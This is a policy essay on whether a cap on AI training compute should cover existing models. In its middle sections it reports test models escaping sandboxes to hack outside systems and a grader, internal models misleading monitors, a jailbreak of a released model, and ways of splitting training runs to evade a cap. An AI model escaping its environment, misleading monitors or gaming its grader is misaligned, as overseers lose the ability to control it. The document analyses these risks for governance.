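The clearest cases of a government making companies destroy trained models come from American consumer protection law. In several settlements, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies that obtained data improperly to delete the models they trained on it, reasoning that they should not keep what they built from that data.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC alleged that it had misled people about its use of facial recognition and had kept the photos of customers who closed their accounts. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, any numerical descriptions of people's faces it had created without their consent, and any models it had developed with customers' photos or videos. It had 90 days to destroy the models and then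 had to confirm in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so.

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, ran Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. In 2022 it paid a $1.5 million penalty for collecting children's data without proper parental consent. It also agreed to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, and to confirm this in a sworn statement. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition to flag suspected shoplifters, and the system often flagged innocent people. Its 2023 settlement banned it from such surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and the models built from them. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies that had received the images or models to delete them and confirm in writing that they had.

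The orders therefore relied on the companies' own statements that they had complied, backed by record-keeping duties and the threat of prosecution or fines. None of the orders set up a technical test to confirm that the files had been deleted, which is difficult to verify.

The models were also tiny by current standards. The orders do not give their training compute, but it can be roughly estimated. A facial recognition network typical of the late 2010s needs some 7 × 10¹⁰ operations to learn from one image once, so a hundred million such steps would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. Kurbo's software probably needed no more than that. Llama 3.1-405B took more than five million times as much. Models of this older, smaller kind are cheap to replace, and Everalbum's business, renamed Paravision, said that before the settlement was announced it had already released a newer model that used none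 of the photos. A developer ordered to delete a frontier model would have far more to lose, and so more reason to keep a hidden copy.

### Why a ban on size is different

These laws give some support to a government that wants to roll back existing models. The EU can take a lawfully released model off its market, at least on paper, but the Commission would act because a developer had failed in its duties or because a particular model was dangerous. American companies have agreed to destroy models, but they did so to settle FTC accusations that they had broken the law. Neither precedent covers a model that was lawful when its owner trained it and whose only fault is the amount of compute used. The Sanders–Casar bill would go further by banning possession of models with certain abilities, but it is not law.

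The EU's grace periods are also a poor template for a cap. They are meant to give developers time to comply by writing missing documents or adding safeguards. Even the prohibitions in Article 5 apply to practices, which an owner can stop while keeping the model. But an owner cannot reduce the compute already spent on training, so if a cap covered existing models, a grace period would only delay the removal of those above it.

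## Are the models already deployed dangerous enough to withdraw?

The laws described so far let a regulator act against a particular model that is dangerous or whose developer has broken a rule. To justify rolling back all over-cap models as dangerous, a government would have to show that, as a group, they do more harm than good. The evidence from 2026 only partly supports that claim. Models on sale have shown real danger mainly in hacking, and the most alarming findings concern models that companies had not released.

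### How to weigh danger against value

Danger justifies withdrawing a model if withdrawal would prevent more expected harm than the value it would destroy. For one model over one year, the condition is:

H × (1 − s) × (1 − r) > V

H is the expected harm from the model without safeguards, and s is the share of that harm that safeguards prevent. r is the share of the remaining harm that would happen anyway because people would turn to another tool. V is the value users would lose after switching to the next best product.

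Nobody can measure these quantities well, but invented figures show how they interact. If H is $100 billion, safeguards prevent 99 per cent of it, and half of the rest would happen even after withdrawal, then withdrawal prevents $0.5 billion of harm a year. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, so that the safeguards prevent only 90 per cent of H, withdrawal prevents $5 billion a year.

The value of r depends on how many models a government removes. An attacker who loses one model can switch to another of similar ability, so withdrawing just one prevents little harm. Rolling back every model above a cap would leave attackers with weaker models and copies of open-weight ones. This would prevent more harm per model, but honest users would have worse substitutes, so V would rise too.

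The harm can come from misuse or from loss of control. In misuse, a person uses the model to do damage, such as breaking into a company's computers. In loss of control, the model does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, and people cannot readily stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, links misuse to the safeguards around a model and how well the developer tests them. He links loss of control to how carefully the developer trains the model, how well anyone can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. A filter that screens users' requests does little against loss of control, since the user's request may be innocent.

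### Hacking, and a withdrawal that lasted under three weeks

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could attack software. The company sent it to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). In a June essay, Amodei wrote that the model had shown that frontier AI poses "very real risks to cybersecurity", including possible disruption of the financial sector and critical infrastructure.

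In June Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public with stronger safeguards, and kept Mythos 5 restricted. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To ensure it complied, Anthropic disabled them for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

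The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbroken model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In the formula's terms, Anthropic was arguing that r was close to 1 and that withdrawal therefore prevented almost nothing. The argument is sound if the demonstration was typical of what the technique could do, but only Anthropic's account of the demonstration is public.

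Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Still, Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, an analyst's commentary, treats this as the basic problem with releasing such models to the public, since people will look for ways around the safeguards and apparently found one soon after the launch.

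Both models were back by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable had a new classifier, a filter that detects and blocks dangerous requests, which stopped the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That is a good result against a known technique, but a patient attacker might still get through. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic could reduce that chance by suspending accounts that keep triggering the classifier.

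This is the closest precedent for withdrawing deployed models because of danger, and it gives little support to a rollback based on size. The government chose two models, apparently for what they could do, and left Anthropic's other models on sale. It did not require the company to delete anything, and a better safeguard was enough to end the suspension.

### Encryption and biological weapons

Late in November, rumours spread that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them by 30 November, and some experts said some of the claims were probably overblown (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

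A discovery of this kind would be a weak reason to withdraw the model, because people could still use the attack after the model was gone. The discovery could also help defenders if they replaced the affected algorithms before criminals found the same flaws.

The evidence on biological weapons is also hard to use. MIRI noted that in 2025 AI companies began to say they could not rule out that their models gave novices substantial help in developing biological or chemical weapons. Such a statement describes the limits of a company's tests. It is a good reason to add safeguards, but not an estimate of how much more a novice can do with a model's help. Amodei's June essay, which treated the danger from hacking as proven, said only that biological risks "may soon follow".

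A single biological attack could kill far more people than a cyberattack, so even a small increase in its probability could outweigh much of a model's everyday value. A regulator deciding whether a model on sale creates such an increase would need to compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. The test should include the model's safeguards, because customers get the model with them in place. A test without safeguards would be more relevant to open-weight models, whose users can remove them, and to the risk of theft.

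### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had accessed four other publicly available services, MeriTalk reported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked, and also tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

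Other companies had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from third-party evaluators' test environments and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after an error in a test setup gave the model internet access.

Several leading developers failed in similar ways, which is strong evidence that they cannot reliably keep their models within bounds, but weaker evidence for withdrawing released models. All of these incidents happened during tests, and an unreleased model was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. However, customers routinely give released models access to the internet, so a tendency seen in tests could also cause trouble in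 ordinary use.

Amodei worried mainly that a more capable swarm with similarly poor alignment might, within 6 to 12 months of September, take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's forecast. If it is right, it justifies holding back the next generation of models more than recalling the current one.

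### MIRI's 2025 judgement, a year later

In 2025, MIRI's view was that frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense", which referred only to superintelligence and the automated AI research that could produce it. A model that helps criminals break into banks is dangerous in the ordinary sense, but it might not bring superintelligence any closer.

MIRI also expressed the view cautiously. It thought frontier models might already be near some of the dangerous capabilities, and warned that tests can miss what a model can do, because testers may fail to draw out its full ability or the test may not resemble real conditions. MIRI found it plausible that AI could do frontier AI research by itself within a couple of years.

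Since then, people have come to see the models as closer to dangerous in both senses. Amodei's statements on hacking concern the ordinary sense. On MIRI's concern, he wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation. But according to the November essay, AI could not yet build its own successor without human intervention and understanding, though it might be able to soon. So MIRI's judgement was probably still right for the models on sale at the end of 2026, but by a much smaller margin than a year before. Whether people could use those models to build stronger ones despite a cap is a separate problem.

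### What the companies have slowed down

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, leaders at four of the largest AI companies endorsed slower development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounts that the endorsements began with an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, responded that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need "to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct.

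Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and those countries would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Neither the three steps nor the other leaders' short endorsements included taking a model off the market.

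Former Trump official David Sacks objected that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei accepted that democracies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China. This objection is weaker against withdrawing a model from the public, because its developer could still use it for research.

In the essay of 30 November, Amodei announced three restraints on Anthropic's own models, which some press reports conflated. They included pausing the general release of new frontier models until the company improved its classifiers against misuse, and limiting the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The company had found the classifiers below the standard "that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

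As the third measure, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the weights against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei stated that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that whenever a model advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using it in research on future capabilities.

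The pretraining delay and the 14-day wait may not change much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that favours a much longer slowdown. In the model, the pretraining delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The forecasts are highly uncertain, but they suggest that internal use of finished models affects the pace of progress more than a short gap between training runs.

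*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic had not withdrawn any models, including Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic evidently considers its classifiers good enough for these models, though not for stronger ones. It knows more than outsiders about how people misuse its products, but it also has a large financial interest in selling them. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record.

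Amodei's proposals for legislation could go further than the company's own measures. They include blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". If a legislature applied this to existing deployments, it could withdraw a model whose safeguards had failed, regardless of how much compute its developer had used.

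### The case for leaving released models in use

More than a billion people use AI, and no catastrophe has followed. That record is good evidence about common kinds of misuse, since a model that made serious crime easy for ordinary users would probably have caused visible damage by now, but it is poor evidence about rare disasters. When an event has not occurred in T years, the highest annual rate that fits the record at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/T. Four years of popular chatbots without a catastrophe would be compatible with a rate as high as 0.75 a year, if the danger had been constant. Fable 5 had been public for only about six months by December 2026, so its own record rules out almost nothing.

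The safeguards are a better argument against withdrawal. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's approach to superintelligence "woefully inadequate", but accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from economic and social effects. This concession carries more weight than a developer's own assurance because Mowshowitz has argued for much stricter control of the companies. The main evidence against relying on safeguards is the June jailbreak, which Anthropic blocked within weeks.

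Withdrawal would also take tools away from defenders. Organisations with access to Mythos can use it to look for weaknesses in their own software and repair them. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If a government withdrew the closed models, law-abiding defenders would lose them at once, while attackers could continue with open-weight models or stolen copies. Defenders would be even worse off if attackers had already used a model to find flaws that had not yet been repaired.

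Training compute is also a poor guide to which models are dangerous. A cap of 10²⁵ operations would cover GPT-4, but Amodei describes the models of 2023 as too weak to act coherently as agents or to carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. MIRI would ideally limit capabilities, but it uses compute because developers can estimate it before training. They learn a model's capabilities only after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. That reason does not apply to a model already in use.

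On this evidence, released over-cap models do not meet the test for withdrawal as a group. A government has good reason to suspend an individual model if people can get around its safeguards and obtain dangerous help that they could not easily get elsewhere. Better evidence that models help with biological weapons could change the judgement for several models at once, since people who lost access to one could switch to a rival that gives similar help.

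### Stronger models inside the companies

The answer may be different for unreleased models. Mills cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who describe internal models far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can release these models safely. The sources say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or mislead monitors about it. The sources are anonymous, but their concern fits Anthropic's decision to limit its own use of a frontier model.

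Keeping a model inside a company reduces misuse, because far fewer people can give it instructions. It does less to prevent loss of control, since the model may work for long periods on the company's own systems. A thief who copied the weights would get abilities that nobody can buy, which makes r close to zero for most of the harm. Outsiders also have fewer chances to notice a fault. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to that of its employees, but far more people probe a public model every day.

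The public would lose less from a ban on using an unreleased model, at least at first, because no customer depends on it. The ban would still hinder research.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment, as well as commercial releases, that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this but expects officials to face disputed judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. The June order restricted some internal use by barring Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as its foreign customers, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

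## Could existing models be used to get around the cap?

A cap on training compute is meant to limit what AI can do. Existing over-cap models could weaken that limit without anyone breaking the law. Their owners could train them further, spend more compute on running them, train smaller models on their outputs, or have them do research that makes training more efficient. A government needs to know how much each route would add to AI capabilities if it grandfathers these models, and how long the effect would last if it rolls them back.

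### More post-training

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
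| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with about the same loss. GPT-4.5 scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o, despite having a clearly better loss than either model. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three Claude Sonnet models, from 3.5 to 3.7, while loss hardly changed. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of post-training, because o1 and o3 also use more compute on each answer.

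The best score on an index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the change roughly coincided with the spread of reinforcement learning. Anthropic warned that a limit based on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. A cap that counted only pre-training would also push them that way.

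The MIRI draft agreement largely prevents this by limiting each post-training run on an old model to 10²³ operations. Leading companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 noted, so any comparison with current practice is rough. If a model was trained with 10²⁶ operations and a tenth of them went to reinforcement learning, that stage used 10²⁵, a hundred times MIRI's limit. Even a share of 1 per cent would be ten times the limit. A large gain might still be possible within the limit, since MIRI concedes that nobody knows well how post-training compute affects performance, and a better method could achieve more with the same amount.

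The draft sets no running total for each model, so a developer could also split a long run into many short ones. This takes little extra work, because a developer can stop reinforcement learning at almost any point, save the weights and resume later. A run of just under 10²² operations would need no approval. By MIRI's figures for chip speed, a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips could finish one such run in about 17 minutes and a hundred in little more than a day.

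Inspectors at a large data centre would probably notice repeated small training runs on the same model. They could object under Article I of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and the head of the technical body it proposes could immediately lower the thresholds for 30 days. But the draft's list of approved training techniques also doesn't apply to runs below 10²² operations, so developers could use them to try new methods. A cumulative compute limit for each model would be a simpler remedy.

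### More inference, and distillation

A model can often do better if it reasons for longer, attempts a problem many times, or works with copies of itself. None of this changes the model's weights, so a training cap doesn't apply. The MIRI draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" also excludes techniques that don't change the weights, such as prompting. People could therefore keep finding better ways to organise copies of an old model.

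A model's owner has the most to gain from running it with extra compute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. However, the owner has to pay for the extra compute on every task, and the benefit ends if a government withdraws the model.

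Distillation can make the benefit of using an existing model permanent. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1-405B to generate 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on them. Generating the solutions takes about 8 × 10²² operations of inference, which do not count towards the cap. Training the smaller model takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹¹, or 1.8 × 10²² operations. The 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train Llama do not count towards the smaller model's total.

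The smaller model's gain in ability would depend on the task and the quality of the solutions. Developers apparently find distillation worthwhile for their own products. In the discussion that backslashN started, Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.8 may owe some of its ability to distillation from the larger Mythos 5. The MIRI draft lets monitored runs use methods that existed before the agreement, so it would probably permit distillation unless the technical body left it off its list of permitted methods. Withdrawing the over-cap model would stop new outputs, but developers would still have those they had saved.

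### AI systems that do AI research

An over-cap model could also help researchers find more efficient training methods, so that a new model trained below the cap could do what once took far more compute. This route could have the largest effect of the four, because those methods would benefit every later model.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

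The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a much lower estimate of 1.15 to 1.2, on the grounds that AI mainly speeds up engineering, which is only one part of the work. The internal models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace, although, as Mowshowitz points out, the public models alone could suggest that.

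If METR is right, AI must be more than doubling the rate at which training efficiency improves. Progress depends on both training compute and efficiency, so if compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, infers that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. The company's staff informally put it at 12 times. Both numbers are rough, and Cotra's assumes that researchers' labour and experimental compute matter about equally.

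A cap could slow this research by making experiments harder. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which spending on compute drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. But the model assumes away the possibility that matters most here, that AI research could speed itself up without more compute. Past discoveries also suggest that a limit on the size of training runs would leave much research unaffected. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists FlashAttention, a technique that speeds up language models, at about 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about a sixteenth of the level at which the MIRI draft would even require approval.

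### Breakout time and the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. This interval, known as the breakout time, was meant to let other governments detect a violation and respond. Iran had to limit its future enrichment and also give up most of the enriched uranium it already held.

A proposal from September 2026 applies the same reasoning to AI. A government would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to build a dangerous model starting from the permitted ones, and set its limits so that this took at least two to three years. A model counts as dangerous if it could improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack on people. The target allows for error. If a pause designed for three years lasted only one, governments could still react, but a pause designed for one year might last only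 four months.

On this view, a model can be too dangerous to keep even if it does no harm itself, because a capable AI speeds up work on its successor. Having half the uranium needed for a bomb, by contrast, does not help anyone enrich the rest. The proposal therefore calls for destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Mythos/Fable 5.1. Its author calls this choice of models a gut instinct and accepts that a pause could work with GPT-6 still in use, though with less room for error.

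A government could also lengthen the breakout time by limiting chips. For example, a pause that permitted GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might give the same breakout time as one that permitted only the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. The limits would change with events, so if someone leaked a method that made training 20 per cent more efficient, the authorities might destroy the strongest permitted model and fall back on the one before it.

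The argument for deleting existing models is sound, but the proposal's own estimates suggest that deletion would provide only part of the delay needed. By those estimates, self-improving AI is one to two years away at current rates, and the best open-weight models are six to eight months behind the closed ones. Since a violator could start from an open-weight model, deleting every closed one would add eight months at most. That gives a breakout time of roughly one and a half to just over two and a half years, which might still fall short of the target. Limits on chips and research would have to provide the rest of the delay. Scher and colleagues also worry that existing chips make breakout too quick, and think that a country might need a decade or more to break out if governments decommissioned the chips and their supply chain.

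Breakout time is also hard to measure. Inspectors in Iran could weigh uranium and count centrifuges, but nobody can measure how close anyone is to building a dangerous AI. METR had unusual access to one company's data, and its range for that company's current speed of progress is still wide enough to change an estimated breakout time by a factor of more than two.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The commenter backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need.

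### How long would a rollback last?

Even if nobody cheats, better training methods will let developers build stronger models below the cap. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a model trained at the cap will match one that would take C_cap × gᵗ operations with today's methods. It therefore catches up with an over-cap model trained with C_old operations after:

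t = log(C_old / C_cap) / log(g)

MIRI uses a value of 3 for g. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate it at about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, and used families of Llama models to estimate how much that score rises with compute when the training method stays the same. They then calculated how much the scores of frontier models had risen beyond what their compute explained. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50, because it is based on only three model families. For the most efficient models, rather than the most capable, they found about 9.

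The table gives the catch-up time in years for several gaps. The column for 1.5 shows what might happen if governments greatly slowed research.

| Over-cap model and cap | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ against 10²⁴ | 11.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) against 10²⁴ | 15.3 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 10²⁶ against 10²⁵ | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ (a guess for Fable 5.0) against 10²⁶ | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

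These times apply only if the over-cap model was trained with today's methods. For older models, some of the time has already passed. At g = 3, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would have matched GPT-4 about 2.8 years after its release in March 2023, so deleting GPT-4 now would gain nothing. The time in the last row may also be too long. Nesov estimates that methods developed since Fable 5.0's pre-training already give about a threefold gain. If so, a company could immediately train an equally capable model under a cap of 10²⁶, and removing Fable 5.0 would gain little more than the time needed for the new run.

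The formula also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate every year and at every scale. The second assumption, which Ho and colleagues made for lack of data, is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that innovations help far more at large scales than at small ones, and that a single change of architecture accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute. Progress at a low cap could therefore be slower than at the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also emphasises a few large changes, which would make catch-up come in jumps at unpredictable times.

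Distillation and AI-run research could both shorten the wait. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, so their estimate leaves out what a developer could gain by training on an over-cap model's outputs. AI-run research could have a larger effect. If efficiency improved 2.5 to 3 times as fast as a baseline of g = 6, as Cotra's reasoning might imply, a hundredfold gap would close in about a year.

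Without limits on research, a rollback would delay capabilities by a few years at most before lawful new models matched the deleted ones and then overtook them. MIRI's draft restricts research partly for this reason. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the smallest chip cluster that inspectors must monitor also shrinks to a third of its size each year, so a limit equivalent to 16 H100s would have to fall below two within two years.

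A rollback could slow AI research, since researchers would lose the AI systems that now do much of their work. The benefit of this slowdown would be greatest for models that companies use internally, because most of this research takes place inside companies. A ban on using those models for AI research could achieve much of the same effect without deleting them, if inspectors could tell such research from other work.

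## What happened when environmental and safety rules exempted existing assets?

American law exempts older cars, power plants and buildings from many of the rules that apply to new ones. Economists have studied the results for more than forty years and found that owners often keep an exempt asset longer than they would have if there had been no rule.

### Why owners keep exempt assets

Economists use the term vintage-differentiated regulation for rules that are stricter for newer assets. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, the working-paper version of a survey published in 2006, explains the effect with a simple model. A firm pays M for a machine, which earns net revenue NR each year. Its maintenance cost C(t) rises with its age t, and the interest rate is r. Competing firms keep adding machines until a new one only just pays for itself over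 its life T:

∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt = M

An owner retires a machine when maintaining it costs as much as the machine earns. A strict rule for new machines makes them more expensive, so firms delay buying them until output prices, and therefore revenue per machine, have risen enough to cover the extra cost. Old machines also earn this higher revenue, so it is profitable to maintain them for longer.

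If the interest rate is zero and maintenance costs rise by a fixed amount c each year, the two conditions give T = √(2M/c). An owner would keep a $50 million machine for 10 years if its maintenance cost rose by $1 million a year. A rule that added $22 million to the price of a new machine would extend this to 12 years. In the extreme case, a ban on new machines, the owner keeps the old one for as long as customers will pay enough to cover its maintenance.

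Such a rule can even increase pollution for a while if the old machines are dirtier. In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht used data on how prices affect car sales and scrapping to estimate the effect of the 1981 US emission standards for new cars. As Stavins recounts, Gruenspecht found that the standards reduced new-car sales by 2 to 5 per cent over the first five years. Because people kept their older cars, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 per cent higher over the first four years than without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 per cent higher. Nitrogen oxides fell throughout. He estimated that by 1990 carbon monoxide would be 4.5 per cent below the level without the standards, and hydrocarbons 15 per cent below. He also estimated that a $250 bounty for scrapping 15-year-old cars would give better results than the standards.

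The car standards succeeded in the long run. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues found in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that new American vehicles emit over 99 per cent less air pollution per mile than they did when standards began in 1967. Cars wear out fairly quickly, and much sooner than power plants, so the cleaner ones eventually replaced the rest.

### Coal plants under the Clean Air Act

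The Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal emission limits for new power plants but not for existing ones. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit process for new plants and substantially modified old ones. In effect, the review required new coal-fired power plants to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites an official estimate of $25 million to $150 million to install a scrubber on a 100-megawatt boiler.

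Legislators expected the exempt plants to close after about 30 years, but over 40 per cent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. By 2012, close to 20 per cent of American coal capacity was more than 50 years old, according to Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* in The Regulatory Review. Owners also ran their plants more heavily. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air* (2003) shows that coal plants produced 59 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1989 and 71 per cent in 2000. Plants that opened during those years made up only about 3 per cent of coal capacity, so they explain little of the increase.

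The exemption was not the only reason, since by the early 1980s utilities had also learned how to refurbish ageing plants so that they stayed efficient. *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2022 study, used differences in sulphur dioxide rules between states to separate the causes. It found that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, and added about 1,150 operating hours a year. This implies that the annual chance of retirement fell from about 4 per cent to 1.6 per cent. If those rates stayed constant, half of a group of boilers would close within 17 years without the exemption and within 43 years with it.

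The damage to society is much less certain. The published study estimates that the extra sulphur dioxide did up to $2.5 billion of damage a year, whereas the 2022 draft put the figure at $65 billion for 1998 alone. Earlier findings on pollution also conflict. One study that Stavins reviews found that regulation raised the average age of plants by more than 22 per cent between 1969 and 1983, but that age mostly had no significant effect on emissions. Another found that utilities used their new plants less than their old ones because scrubbers were expensive to run.

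### What counts as a modification?

An owner could rebuild an exempt plant piece by piece until hardly anything old was left. To prevent this, the law ends the exemption if the owner makes "any physical change" that increases emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) excluded routine maintenance but never defined it, and utilities began to spread their rebuilding work over several years so it would look routine. A developer could do much the same with post-training runs under the MIRI draft agreement.

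In 1988 the EPA ruled that a large overhaul by Wisconsin Electric was a modification, and a court agreed in 1990. In 1999 the government sued seven utilities and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work done as long as 20 years earlier. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) reports that the government demanded that they install modern pollution controls or shut the plants immediately, and sought fines of up to $27,500 a day for each violation. The companies replied that the work was only maintenance.

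The rule also discouraged improvements. In 2000 Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a newer, more reliable design that would have saved fuel. An EPA official ruled that the replacement was a major modification, so the company agreed to keep the plant's output at its earlier level.

In 2003 the EPA tried to settle the question by letting owners replace parts with equivalent ones if the work cost no more than 20 per cent of the value of the generating unit and left its basic design unchanged. A federal appeals court struck this down in 2006, mainly because Congress had written "any" physical change, according to the Department of Justice's *EPA v. New York* petition. The EPA is still adjusting the programme, and in May 2026 it proposed to let companies build foundations and offices before they have a permit, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes Rule to Redefine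 “Begin Actual Construction”*.

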